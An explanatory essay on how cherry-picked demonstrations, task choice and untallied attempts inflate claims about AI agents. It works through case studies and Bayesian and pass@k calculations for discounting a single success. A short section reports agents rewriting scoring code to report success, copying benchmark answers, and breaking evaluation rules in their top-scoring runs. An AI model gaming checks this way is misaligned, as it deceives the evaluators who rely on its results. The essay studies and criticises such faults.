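# Correcting for Cherry-Picked Demonstrations When Judging AI Agent Capabilities

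## What selection does to the evidence about AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a robot body. Companies that build agents publish evidence of what the agents can do, such as videos of finished tasks, scores on standard tests and accounts of hard problems solved. They usually choose this evidence after seeing the results, so it is a poor guide to what someone else would get by running the same agent. Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias. Investors have dealt with it for much longer than AI researchers have, and many of their methods for discounting an impressive record also apply to agents.

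### Agents, attempts and benchmarks

A language model on its own only produces text. To make it an agent, developers add a scaffold (also called a "harness"), the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a test of an agent is always a test of the model and scaffold working together. A different scaffold can change the score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested the coding model DeepSWE-preview in two scaffolds. The model solved 34.4% of the tasks on average in the scaffold its developers had used in training, and 31.4% in the researchers' own minimal scaffold.

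An attempt is one complete run of an agent on one task. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in that experiment, consists of 500 real problem reports from popular Python projects. The agent edits the project's code, and the task counts as solved if the tests that used to fail now pass and nothing else breaks. Most published scores come from a single attempt at each task.

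### Why two attempts end differently

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it normally draws each token at random from a set of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Runs still differ at temperature zero, where the model should always take the most likely token. As Bjarnason and colleagues explain, rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch requests together alter the calculation slightly, and scores at temperature zero varied about as much as they did with random draws. The agent's environment adds more variation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, a 2025 paper on measuring such inconsistency, lists tool errors, timeouts, retry rules and outside services among the causes.

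These small differences grow in an agent because the model reads its earlier steps before choosing the next one. Opening a different file early can lead to a different diagnosis of the bug and then a different fix. Bjarnason and colleagues compared runs token by token and found that the runs often diverged within the first few percent of their length.

The effect of selection on scores is easy to underrate because averaging over 500 tasks hides most of it. Across ten repeats of the whole benchmark, each agent's lowest and highest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results on individual tasks varied much more. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five.

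Those were modest open-weight models, and the best of them was also the most consistent, so the exact figures may not hold for a leading agent. But leading agents vary too, at least on tasks near the limit of their ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes repeated attempts by a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at open problems from mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. The model solved one problem in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three attempts each. Budgets and scaffold settings differed between some of these attempts, so not all of the variation is due to chance. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran many agent configurations repeatedly on four tasks and found that 42% of the configuration-task combinations finished in some runs but not in others. Among the genuine attempts, more than half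 of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of the same configuration.

### A thousand people tossing coins

Suppose 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times. The chance of ten heads is 1 in 1,024, so on average about one person will get all heads. That person can show an accurate, unedited video of the streak, but it doesn't help predict their next ten tosses, which will average five heads like everyone else's.

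If somebody had picked out that same person before the tossing began, ten heads would be good grounds for suspecting the coin. The video is the same in both cases, but the cases differ in when the choosing took place and how many other videos there were to choose from.

Some agents are much better than others, but a chosen success shows only that an agent's success rate is above zero, not how far above. An announcement that GPT-6 Astra had solved Erdős problem 74 would read just like an announcement that it had solved problem 548, although the model succeeded every time on one and once in three attempts on the other.

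### Four places where selection enters

The most familiar kind of selection is choosing which attempt to show. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in commercial web applications, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which the model Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Claude Opus's best run also scored 0.80. If a developer showed only the best run of each, the models would appear tied, but a customer who relied on Qwen to file expenses would soon see much worse results.

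The choice of task can also make an agent look more capable than it is. Erdős problems range from famous conjectures to questions that hardly anyone had tried. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs the website that catalogues them. He and Adamczewski write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the ones AI solved were obscure and yielded to straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Others, such as the unit distance conjecture, were famous and had remained unsolved despite many papers. A count of solved problems mixes the two kinds. For the paper's benchmark, Bloom therefore picked 68 problems that he thought both important and difficult, before seeing how the models would do on them. Five models each got one attempt at each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

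Selection also occurs when developers test several variants of a system, each with its own model, prompt, settings and scaffold, and present the one that scored best. Some of its lead may be luck. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured how large a part luck can play. They gave coding agents a program that predicts flight delays and told them to improve it, running each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. Repeated runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107 on the accuracy scale, while the averages of the best and worst pairings were only 0.0095 apart. Anyone who compared two pairings on three runs each would have ranked the weaker one higher 28 to 44% of the time. These pairings were close in quality, and a few runs are enough to rank variants that differ a lot. But developers who tune an agent for a benchmark are often choosing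 among similar variants.

The last choice is which projects people hear about at all. The mathematician Tao (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that, for AI results in his field, "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Early in 2026 two researchers, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, tried to supply the denominator with a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported the resulting success rate as one to two percent, at a time when the successes were going viral. Newer models have exceeded that rate, but the gap between how often AI seemed to succeed and how often it did succeed didn't depend on how good the models were.

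Unlike the other kinds of selection, selection among projects can mislead readers without anyone hiding anything. If twenty groups each make one attempt and one succeeds, that group can truthfully report that it tried once. The other nineteen have nothing to announce. Readers see a success on the first attempt, and they can't learn about the failures by questioning the group that succeeded.

The choices of variant, task and attempt also multiply. If a company tries each of five variants five times on each of four tasks and releases one clip, it has selected that clip from a hundred attempts. If nine other companies did the same and found nothing worth showing, the clip is the one shown out of a thousand attempts, as in the coin example.

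### Faults that are not selection

Staging, meaning human help that the audience doesn't know about, is a common fault that can inflate a claim no matter which result the developer picked. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, warn that a headline result can overstate an agent's independence unless the experimenters document every intervention. They documented their own in a trial where an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent lost track of login details it already had. Without this list, readers couldn't judge how much of the work was the agent's, and the app would pass for a fully automatic achievement.

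Faulty grading also distorts the evidence. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) collects cases in which agents rewrote the scoring code to report success, or came across the benchmark's answers online and copied them. Grading errors can also understate an agent's ability. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off.

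The answers may also have been in the model's training data, which is called contamination. Kapoor and colleagues note that the test sets of prominent benchmarks often leak into training data, word for word or as close paraphrases.

Discounting for selection does not correct for other faults in a test. For example, a model that has memorised the answer may give it on every attempt, so its developer can truthfully report one attempt and one success without having selected anything. Finding such faults takes other work, such as reading the logs, checking the grader or writing new tasks.

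Selection can make these faults worse because cheating often produces the highest scores. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules on the use of data, for instance by training on the file meant for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka excluded them, the best score fell from 0.8293 to 0.7695. The gaps between the pairings' averages hardly moved, since only about 3% of runs were excluded, but a developer who reported only the top result would have reported a run that broke the rules. It therefore makes sense to check for such faults before applying any discount for luck.

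### Why finance is a useful source of methods

Investment researchers test a strategy with a backtest, which simulates how it would have performed on past prices. Backtests take little effort to run. Bailey and López de Prado (2014) wrote in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* that analysts could already run millions of them, if not billions, and that researchers and investors tend to report only the positive outcomes. Anyone selling a fund has an obvious motive to show the best one. Once the strategy is used in the market, anyone can compare its real returns with the simulated ones, and investors learn from the difference how much to discount a backtest.

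Agent developers work under much the same conditions as in finance. Another attempt is cheap (a run of the flight-delay task cost as little as eight cents with one agent), and a high score helps sell the product. But they mostly lack finance's long history of comparing promises with results, which is the main reason to borrow from finance.

The comparison with investment strategies fails partly because a strategy is a fixed rule, whereas agents improve quickly between the claim and its use. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026. Claude Fable 5 later reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's score as 98%. Luck in choosing a run cannot produce a rise of that size. A careful discount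 may be right for the agent the developer tested and still too large for the one on sale six months later.

The other difference is that people can often check an agent's output directly, whereas a backtest is only a forecast. They can run software, and a checker can verify a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Tao observes that the correctness of such a proof no longer depends on its author's reputation. It doesn't depend on the number of attempts either, but that number still matters to anyone who wants the next problem solved. Epoch AI spent roughly $20,000 on the benchmark run in which GPT-6 Astra solved two Erdős problems. Raising the total to five took over $220,000 across all attempts. The other 63 problems remained unsolved, most after two to five attempts each.

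## Working out what was claimed and what was left out

"Our agent built a web browser" could mean that an agent did it once, that agents usually can, that this agent does it better than others, or that a customer could have one built next week. Each claim needs different evidence. Companies seldom specify which they mean, and an excited reader may assume the strongest. So before discounting a result, a judge has to decide which claim the evidence could support, and then find out how the developer got the result.

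### Four kinds of claim

The most modest claim is that an agent can do a task at all. One success is enough to show this, as long as someone has checked the output and people didn't do the hard part. An agent that writes a working compiler after forty failed attempts has shown that it can write one. Kapoor and colleagues think tests of the most capable agents should look for best-case results like this, because something barely possible today may soon be common, and companies and governments need time to prepare.

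A claim that an agent usually succeeds at a task needs a success rate to support it. The tester has to count every attempt, including failures, on tasks of a stated kind that were chosen before anyone saw the results. The rate applies only to tasks like those. For example, an agent that fixes 90% of small bugs may fix very few large ones.

To show that an agent is better than others, a tester has to give all of them the same tasks, tools, time and budget, tune each with similar care, and repeat the runs enough times to establish that the gap is larger than the variation between runs. Testers run long one-off projects too few times to show this.

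A claim that the agent will work in the buyer's setting needs a trial in that setting, using the buyer's own files and software and the version of the agent being sold.

A result can support one of these claims without supporting the rest. GPT-6 Astra was the best of the five models on Bloom's Erdős problems but usually failed. An agent with a poor average score may be dependable on the one narrow job a buyer has for it.

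The wording of an announcement usually shows what kind of claim is being made. "Built" and "solved" describe a single event, a percentage describes reliability, and "state of the art" is a comparison. If the wording goes beyond what the evidence could show, it's best to judge only the claim the evidence could support. For example, if a company says its agent "handles" refunds and offers one video, it has shown at most that the agent handled one refund.

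### Six questions about the result

- How many attempts did the developer make? The count should include abandoned runs, rehearsals and attempts with earlier variants.
- Who chose the task, and when? A task that an outsider set in advance is much better evidence than one the developer picked after watching the agent succeed.
- What did people do? They may have stepped in during the run, but they may also have written the tests, supplied hints or rebuilt the scaffold when the agent got stuck.
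- What did the developer cut, speed up or reconstruct for the video?
- How much money and time did it take, including the failures?
- Is the product on sale the system in the demonstration? The model, scaffold and budget can all differ, and developers have entered specially customised versions of their models on public leaderboards.

Announcements rarely answer all six questions. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed long real-world trials of agents and found that almost every write-up lacked something basic: a clear statement of what the trial measured, a record of human help, public logs, or an account of the cost. Many of those write-ups were by researchers trying to inform other researchers, and advertisements are unlikely to be more complete.

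### Where to look, and what to assume

The answers are often public, but outside the main announcement. Companies tend to mention editing in a footnote or a video's description, and prompts in a separate technical post. With many new models, they also publish a system card, a long document about how they tested the model and what risks they found. It can contain admissions that an advertisement would be unlikely to include. Kapoor and colleagues note that Anthropic wrote in the card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations", so a high score on those tests no longer revealed much.

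For software, the code repository is the best place to look. Its history records each change and the account that made it, and its automatic checks show whether the program builds. Outsiders use the issue tracker to report what went wrong when they tried the program.

If a developer doesn't say how many attempts the agent made, how the task was chosen, or how much help the agent had, it's reasonable to assume that the developer probably showed the best of several attempts, chose a task the agent was known to handle, and helped with the setup. A developer who succeeded the first time without help would have good reason to mention it. These details may also be left out innocently, since an engineer writing about one aspect of a project may not think to describe the rest, so a judge should drop the assumption when better information turns up. Until then, a success without an attempt count supports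 only the claim that the task can be done. If nobody outside the company can inspect the output, even that claim depends on trusting the company. Regulators have taken legal action over some false AI claims, but that doesn't mean the claims they haven't challenged are true.

### An edited video and its footnote

In December 2023 Google released a video in which a person talks, draws and does tricks with cups while Gemini, then its new AI model, seems to watch and reply in real time. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that Google confirmed it had made the video by giving Gemini still frames and typed prompts, rather than voice or video. This is a well-documented case of a developer showing real outputs while misleading viewers about the inputs, though it wasn't a demonstration of an agent, because Gemini was answering questions rather than carrying out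 a long task.

Google's Gemini demo video had a footnote, which Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* quotes: "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity." The footnote disclosed that the video was sped up, but a careful viewer who read it would still have believed that the model was watching and listening.

Google published fuller answers at the same time in *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a blog post about the prompts behind the video. The post showed that the team had explained the cup game to Gemini, given it a format for recording where the ball was, and worked through two swaps before asking about a third. Chen added that Gemini "won't always get this challenge right" and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused it, but didn't report how often it failed.

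According to the same post, the team had typed out the rules of a geography game that Gemini seems to invent in another scene, and had given the model examples of a right and a wrong guess. The BBC found that, in a scene with a rubber duck, a typed prompt had told the model that the duck squeaked.

According to Fortune (2023), Google vice president Sissie Hsiao told a conference that the video was "completely real" and that all the prompts and responses were real. The responses may well have been real, but viewers were judging whether Gemini could follow live speech and video, and the video contained no evidence of that. It did support the smaller claim that Gemini could answer questions about a series of pictures when given suitable hints.

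### A freelance job, then thirty ordinary tasks

In March 2024 a start-up called Cognition introduced Devin, which it described as the first AI software engineer. One of its videos showed Devin taking a job from the freelance marketplace Upwork, and in the launch text, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs*, Cognition claimed that Devin had "even completed real jobs on Upwork". This is a claim that the agent can do the task at all, so a single success would have been enough to support it.

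A month later the software developer Carl Brown reviewed the video on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs. He concluded that Devin hadn't done the job in the advertisement and had spent its time fixing errors in code it had written. TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* reports that the person who had posted the job then agreed with him. Cognition had also chosen the task. prog.world's *Devin AI*, an informal write-up of the criticism, notes that a search for the job appears on screen in the video. Choosing a suitable job would have been a fair way to show what was possible if Devin had then done it.

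Better evidence became available after Devin went on general sale in December 2024, at $500 a month. Three members of the AI research lab Answer.AI used it for a month on work they wanted done. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) lists all 20 tasks with the result of each: 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive. The testers found no pattern they could have used to predict which tasks would work.

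Devin succeeded at the team's first two tasks, moving data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet and building a planet tracker for a user who gave it instructions from a phone. If the team had written up its results then, it could have truthfully reported two successes out of two. The next 18 tasks produced only one more success, a set of research notes on building a chat bot, and the code in those notes was partly wrong.

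The trial is a limited measure of Devin's general ability. Several of the failures involved nbdev, a programming tool important at Answer.AI but less familiar elsewhere, and one of the inconclusive tasks turned out to be impossible. These weren't faults for Answer.AI's own decision, because the team needed an agent that could cope with its tools. Another company might reasonably have expected a somewhat higher success rate.

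Another buyer did no better, though. *Testing Devin* (2024), by an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI, describes giving Devin ten tasks on the company's chat application, at a total cost of $212. Devin completed one, the simplest, and partly completed another. Together the two buyers counted four full successes in 30 tasks, or 13%. At launch, Cognition had reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems on SWE-bench, an earlier and larger version of the benchmark of real bug reports described above. The two rates are close partly by luck, since the tasks were different and Cognition had had nine months to change the product. Still, anyone who had relied on the benchmark score and ignored the video would have had roughly the right expectations.

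An agent with a low success rate can still be useful. The Liquid AI engineer later wrote, in *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), that Devin still failed at seemingly routine work but was a good investment at $500 a month. It was always available, and one engineer could supervise several of its jobs at once, finishing or correcting each. Whether that arrangement is worthwhile depends on how quickly someone can spot a failure. At Answer.AI, one person spent several hours trying to build a feature with Devin, gave up, and wrote it alone in about 90 minutes.

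### A compiler and a browser

Early in 2026, two companies announced that teams of agents had written very large programs with little human involvement. Both announcements were about the most that agents could do, and neither company was selling its program. Readers could learn more from one announcement than from the other.

Anthropic's demonstration was a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites. Carlini said plainly that he wanted to find out what models "can just barely achieve today".

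He also answered most of the six questions. He had given the same project to each earlier model in the Claude 4 series. Most could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't handle big real programs. He didn't say how many separate attempts he made with Opus 4.6. He did report faults. The compiler needs GCC, the long-established free compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. The new compiler's own assembler and linker, which do the last steps of turning code into a runnable program, were still faulty, so he used GCC's in the demonstration video. The programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with its optimisations turned off.

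Human help is the hardest part to assess. The agents worked without step-by-step guidance, but Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and tools around them. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same kernel bug, he built a system that compiled most of the kernel with GCC and only some files with the new compiler, so that each agent could look for a different bug. When new features kept breaking old ones, he added stricter checks. Kapoor and colleagues list the human role in this project as "monitoring", which seems to understate it, because Carlini diagnosed why the agents were failing and removed the obstacles, even though he didn't write the compiler.

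Outsiders disagreed about the result. The first entry in the project's issue tracker is titled "Hello world does not compile", referring to the simple program that beginners write first. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, calling it "a competent textbook implementation" (quoted in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*). Kapoor and colleagues think some of the dispute arose because people applied different standards, since the compiler was remarkable compared with the work of earlier agents but poor compared with commercial compilers. Carlini had disclosed most of what the critics needed. The evidence supports his claim if one adds that the agents had excellent existing tests and a finished compiler to check their work against.

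The browser came from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, posted on 14 January, Lin wrote that hundreds of agents had spent close to a week "building a web browser from scratch" and had produced over a million lines of code. He linked to the code but included no instructions for building it, and he never quite said that the browser worked. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, did say so, posting that it "kind of works" and that the agents had run for a week without human intervention. His post got over 6 million views, according to Goldman (2026) in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*.

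Two days later the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes (2026) tried to build it. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the programmer reported that none of the last 100 commits (saved versions of the code) compiled cleanly and that the project's automatic checks were failing. Cursor then added instructions, which Willison (2026) followed on 19 January, in a note also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, and got a working browser. It displayed Google's home page and his own site legibly, with unstyled buttons and a garbled tab name.

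The hundred broken commits are less damning than they sound. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) summarises an interview in which Lin explained that he had let the agents introduce small errors because making every version compile would have slowed them all down. At their peak the agents were making thousands of commits an hour. At that rate, a hundred commits cover only a few minutes' work, too short a period to show that the browser had never compiled. But Cursor should have identified a version that did compile, and for the first few days it hadn't.

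According to the interview, nobody could steer a run once it had started, only stop it. But the week without human help followed a good deal of human trial and error. Lin had begun the project by himself in November, and his post describes two ways of coordinating the agents that failed before he found one that worked. "From scratch" also needed qualifying. The agents had used an outside library for some page layouts, which Lin said they perhaps should have written themselves, and one agent had switched JavaScript off because that part wasn't finished.

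It remained unclear whether people had fixed the code and how much the project had cost. In a forum discussion, embedding-shape, the same critic, noticed that the names and email addresses on the commits changed around the time the code began to compile, and suspected that people had made the final repairs. The change doesn't prove this, but it is a reason to ask Cursor. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the project used about 3 billion tokens and cost $10,000 to $50,000, whereas Lin wrote of "trillions of tokens". The lower estimate is hard to believe because a screenshot from Willison's interview, taken during a later run on one part of the browser, appears to show nearly 13 billion tokens after 46 hours on a single machine.

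Cursor's announcement also left out a comparison with a simpler approach. The critic provided one by building another browser with a single agent. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that this browser took three days and 20,000 lines of code, and could display web pages without any outside Rust libraries. The two browsers weren't equally ambitious, and a person directed the single agent throughout. But the result casts doubt on whether a browser of this quality needs a swarm of agents, and on whether a million lines of code is a measure of achievement.

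### Two robot success rates

Even a percentage can leave out most of what a reader needs. In November 2026, two success rates for humanoid robots appeared, 96% and 61%, but these figures alone don't show which robot was better.

The higher figure is Google DeepMind's. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a model that controls robots, and the company reported a trial with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) describes the task in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). On working production lines in Hungary and Germany, a robot picked metal brackets out of a bin in the order the line needed them and put them into the right containers, with 96% success. It used the new model for its arms and hands and another Gemini model to keep track of the work. DeepMind called it a proof of concept and, according to 凤凰网, did not disclose the number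 of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line.

The denominator is therefore an unknown number of attempts at one job, which could be 25 with one failure or 1,000 with 40. It also matters what counts as an attempt. If each bracket counted separately and errors were independent, a robot that got 96% of brackets right would fill a ten-bracket container without a mistake only about 66% of the time (0.96 to the tenth power). If an attempt meant a full container, the robot filled 96% of containers correctly.

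The model did worse at some other jobs. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that in laboratory tests the model closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time, moved a hanging mug to a table 75% of the time, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time. The previous model's success rates were 0%, 29% and 0%, so the improvement was large, but a buyer who wants a robot to sweep should use 52% as the starting estimate.

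The 61% comes from *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The firm gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. We know the total number of episodes, and an outside firm chose the tasks. But the robot was simulated, and 61 was the highest score among several models, so luck may have raised it a little.

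Nobody can tell from these numbers which system would do better if both attempted the same job. The 96% comes from a model built for controlling robots, tested on a single factory job with real metal parts, so it is more relevant to a car maker with brackets to sort, despite the missing details. Someone asking whether ordinary language models can control a robot body would learn more from the 61%, which covers a mixture of simulated tasks and a model built mainly for other purposes.

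### Live demonstrations

A company can remove one kind of selection by demonstrating its agent live, because it can't replace a bad attempt with a better one, as it could in a recorded video. OpenAI gave a live demonstration at its developer conference in San Francisco around the start of October 2026. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’* (2026) recounts that a presenter asked one of the company's new Dots agents for an update on the previous night's user testing. The agent acknowledged the request, then went silent for about ten seconds. When she asked again, it replied that it was still checking, and she joked that it was having a "slow morning".

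The presenter still chooses the task and can rehearse it. If a company tries twenty tasks in private, finds one that its agent completes every time, and demonstrates that one live, the attempt will almost certainly succeed, but the audience will learn nothing about the other nineteen. Rehearsals are attempts too, and the company can use them to reword the prompt, load the right files and fix whatever went wrong. The demonstration would be stronger if someone in the audience set the task, or if it were drawn at random from a list published beforehand.

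Failures on stage are also a biased sample, because people find them funny and share them, while live demonstrations that go as planned get less attention. The ten-second pause was one slow answer from one agent, which is a fairly mild fault. It is no better a guide to how Dots usually perform than a flawless clip would have been.

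## How much one successful run proves

A judge who knows how many attempts a developer made can calculate how much evidence a single success provides. If the developer hasn't disclosed the number, the judge can use the same calculation to see how much the strength of the evidence depends on it.

### The chance of having something to show

Let p be the agent's success rate at a task. Suppose for now that attempts are independent, so that the result of one makes no difference to the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case the developer has at least one success to show, and the chance of that is

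1 − (1 − p)^N

A developer whose agent succeeds 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of getting at least one success to show from 20 attempts (1 − 0.95^20), and a 99.4% chance from 100 attempts. Even if the agent succeeds only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%.

A clip of one success does little to distinguish a weak agent from a much better one when it could have been picked from many attempts. Suppose one agent succeeds 5% of the time and another succeeds half the time. If each gets a single attempt, a success is ten times as likely from the better agent. If each gets 20 attempts, the better agent is almost certain to succeed at least once, but it is only about 1.6 times as likely to do so as the 5% agent. If the developer then discloses that the other 19 attempts failed, the evidence favors the 5% agent, which is about 20,000 times as likely to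 produce that record.

### From a success to an estimate

To estimate an agent's success rate from one success, a judge needs a prior, meaning an opinion about the rate before seeing the result. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible and has an average of 50%. To apply Bayes' theorem, the judge weights each possible rate by the probability that an agent with that rate would have produced the evidence, then averages the rates using those weights.

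Suppose the developer announced a single attempt in advance and it succeeded. An agent with success rate p had probability p of producing this result, so each possible rate gets weight p. If all rates from 0 to 1 were equally likely beforehand, the weighted average rate is the integral of p × p from 0 to 1 divided by the integral of p over the same range, which is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or about 0.67.

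Now suppose the developer made 20 attempts and showed one success, without revealing how the others went. The weight becomes 1 − (1 − p)^20. Its integral is 20/21, and the integral of p times the weight is 1/2 − 1/462. Dividing gives 0.52, barely above the 0.50 the judge started with, because most agents would succeed at least once in 20 attempts. The clip is evidence only against agents that almost never succeed. Even an agent with a 15% success rate has a 96% chance of at least one success in 20, nearly the same as an agent with a 90% rate.

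If the developer reveals that exactly one of 20 attempts succeeded, the weight is 20 × p × (1 − p)^19, which is tiny unless p is small. The average falls to 2/22, or about 0.09, because with a uniform prior the average after s successes in n attempts is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The result is the same whether the developer planned 20 attempts or kept going until one worked, as long as the count is complete.

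The clip could be identical in all three cases. One honestly reported success raised the estimate by 0.17, while learning about the 19 failures lowered it from 0.52 to 0.09. A developer who publishes the clip but not the number of failures may be withholding the more informative evidence.

### When the count is unknown

Usually the judge has to guess the number of attempts. Suppose that 1, 5 and 20 attempts all seem equally likely beforehand, and that the developer would have published nothing without a success. The estimated success rates for those counts are 0.67, 0.57 and 0.52. A plain average of the three would be slightly wrong, because a developer who made more attempts was more likely to get a success, which makes the existence of a clip weak evidence of many attempts. With a uniform prior, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is N/(N + 1), which gives 1/2, 5/6 and 20/21.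 Rescaling those chances to add up to one gives weights of 22%, 36% and 42%, and a weighted average of 0.57.

The prior matters too, and it matters more when the developer discloses less. A judge can think of a prior as a short record of imaginary attempts and add the real attempts to it. The uniform prior is equivalent to one success and one failure. In the table below, the sceptic starts with one success and nine failures, and the optimist with nine successes and one failure.

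| Prior | Before the evidence | One attempt, one success | At least one success in 20 | Exactly one success in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Optimist | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

Seeing one success picked from 20 attempts barely reduces the disagreement between the sceptic and the optimist. Disclosing all 20 results brings them much closer, although the optimist still needs more failures to be convinced. So when people argue about an impressive clip, they are often arguing about their priors.

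The best source for a prior is the record of similar agents on similar tasks. Two buyers had between them given Devin 30 tasks, and it fully completed four. In early 2025, that record would have been a sensible starting point for another coding agent of the same generation, but it would be a poor one for an agent released today.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures with confusingly similar names for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, given by the formula above with k in place of N. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k if the attempts are independent.

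An agent with a 90% success rate gets ten successes in a row only 35% of the time (0.9^10, its pass^10), but it is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten tries (its pass@10). To complete ten tasks in a row nine times out of ten, an agent needs a success rate of about 99%. The gap between pass@10 and pass^10 is even wider for an agent that succeeds half the time, at 99.9% and 0.1%. Someone who asks an agent for ten designs and keeps the best one should look at pass@10, while a shop that lets an agent answer customers all day unsupervised should look at pass^k, for a k much larger than ten.

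In practice nobody knows p, so testers estimate both measures from a limited number of attempts. The obvious shortcut is to put the observed success rate into the formula, but this gives too low a pass@k on average. The unbiased method is to imagine drawing k attempts at random from the n that the tester actually ran, of which c succeeded. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of these selections, C(n − c, k) contain nothing but failures, so the estimate is

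pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in two of ten attempts, 56 of the 252 ways to choose five attempts include no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The shortcut gives 67%. The matching estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k). For an agent with eight successes in ten attempts, this gives a pass^5 of 22%, compared with 33% from the shortcut. The shortcut underestimates an agent when one success is enough and overestimates it when every attempt must succeed.

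### When attempts are not independent

Repeated attempts at the same task have the same outcome more often than these formulas predict. Much of the evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of software tasks AI models can complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and the length of the task.

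This is probably because an average success rate mixes tasks an agent can nearly always do with tasks it can't do at all. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5's results on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

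Suppose the agent had a 50% chance of success on each task with mixed results, which makes its average success rate across all tasks 50%. In ten attempts at every task, it would then solve about 67% of the tasks at least once, instead of the 99.9% the formula predicts. It would solve about 33% all ten times, instead of 0.1%. DeepSWE-preview, the coding model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, shows the same pattern. If its 34.4% success rate had applied equally to every task, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts, but it solved 53%.

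If GPT-5 succeeds on the first attempt at a task picked at random from that group, it has an 83% chance of succeeding on that task again, but its chance on a different task from the group is still 50%. A success that wasn't cherry-picked is therefore good evidence about the task in the video and much weaker evidence about similar tasks.

Dependence between attempts also makes a weak agent less likely to succeed by chance. Nguyen and Fithian model this dependence with a beta-binomial distribution, in which the chance of success varies around its predicted value from task to task, so attempts at the same task are correlated. METR (2026) tried a similar model with a correlation of 0.1. At that level, the 5% agent's chance of at least one success in 20 attempts drops from 64% to 42%, because its successes are concentrated in fewer tasks.

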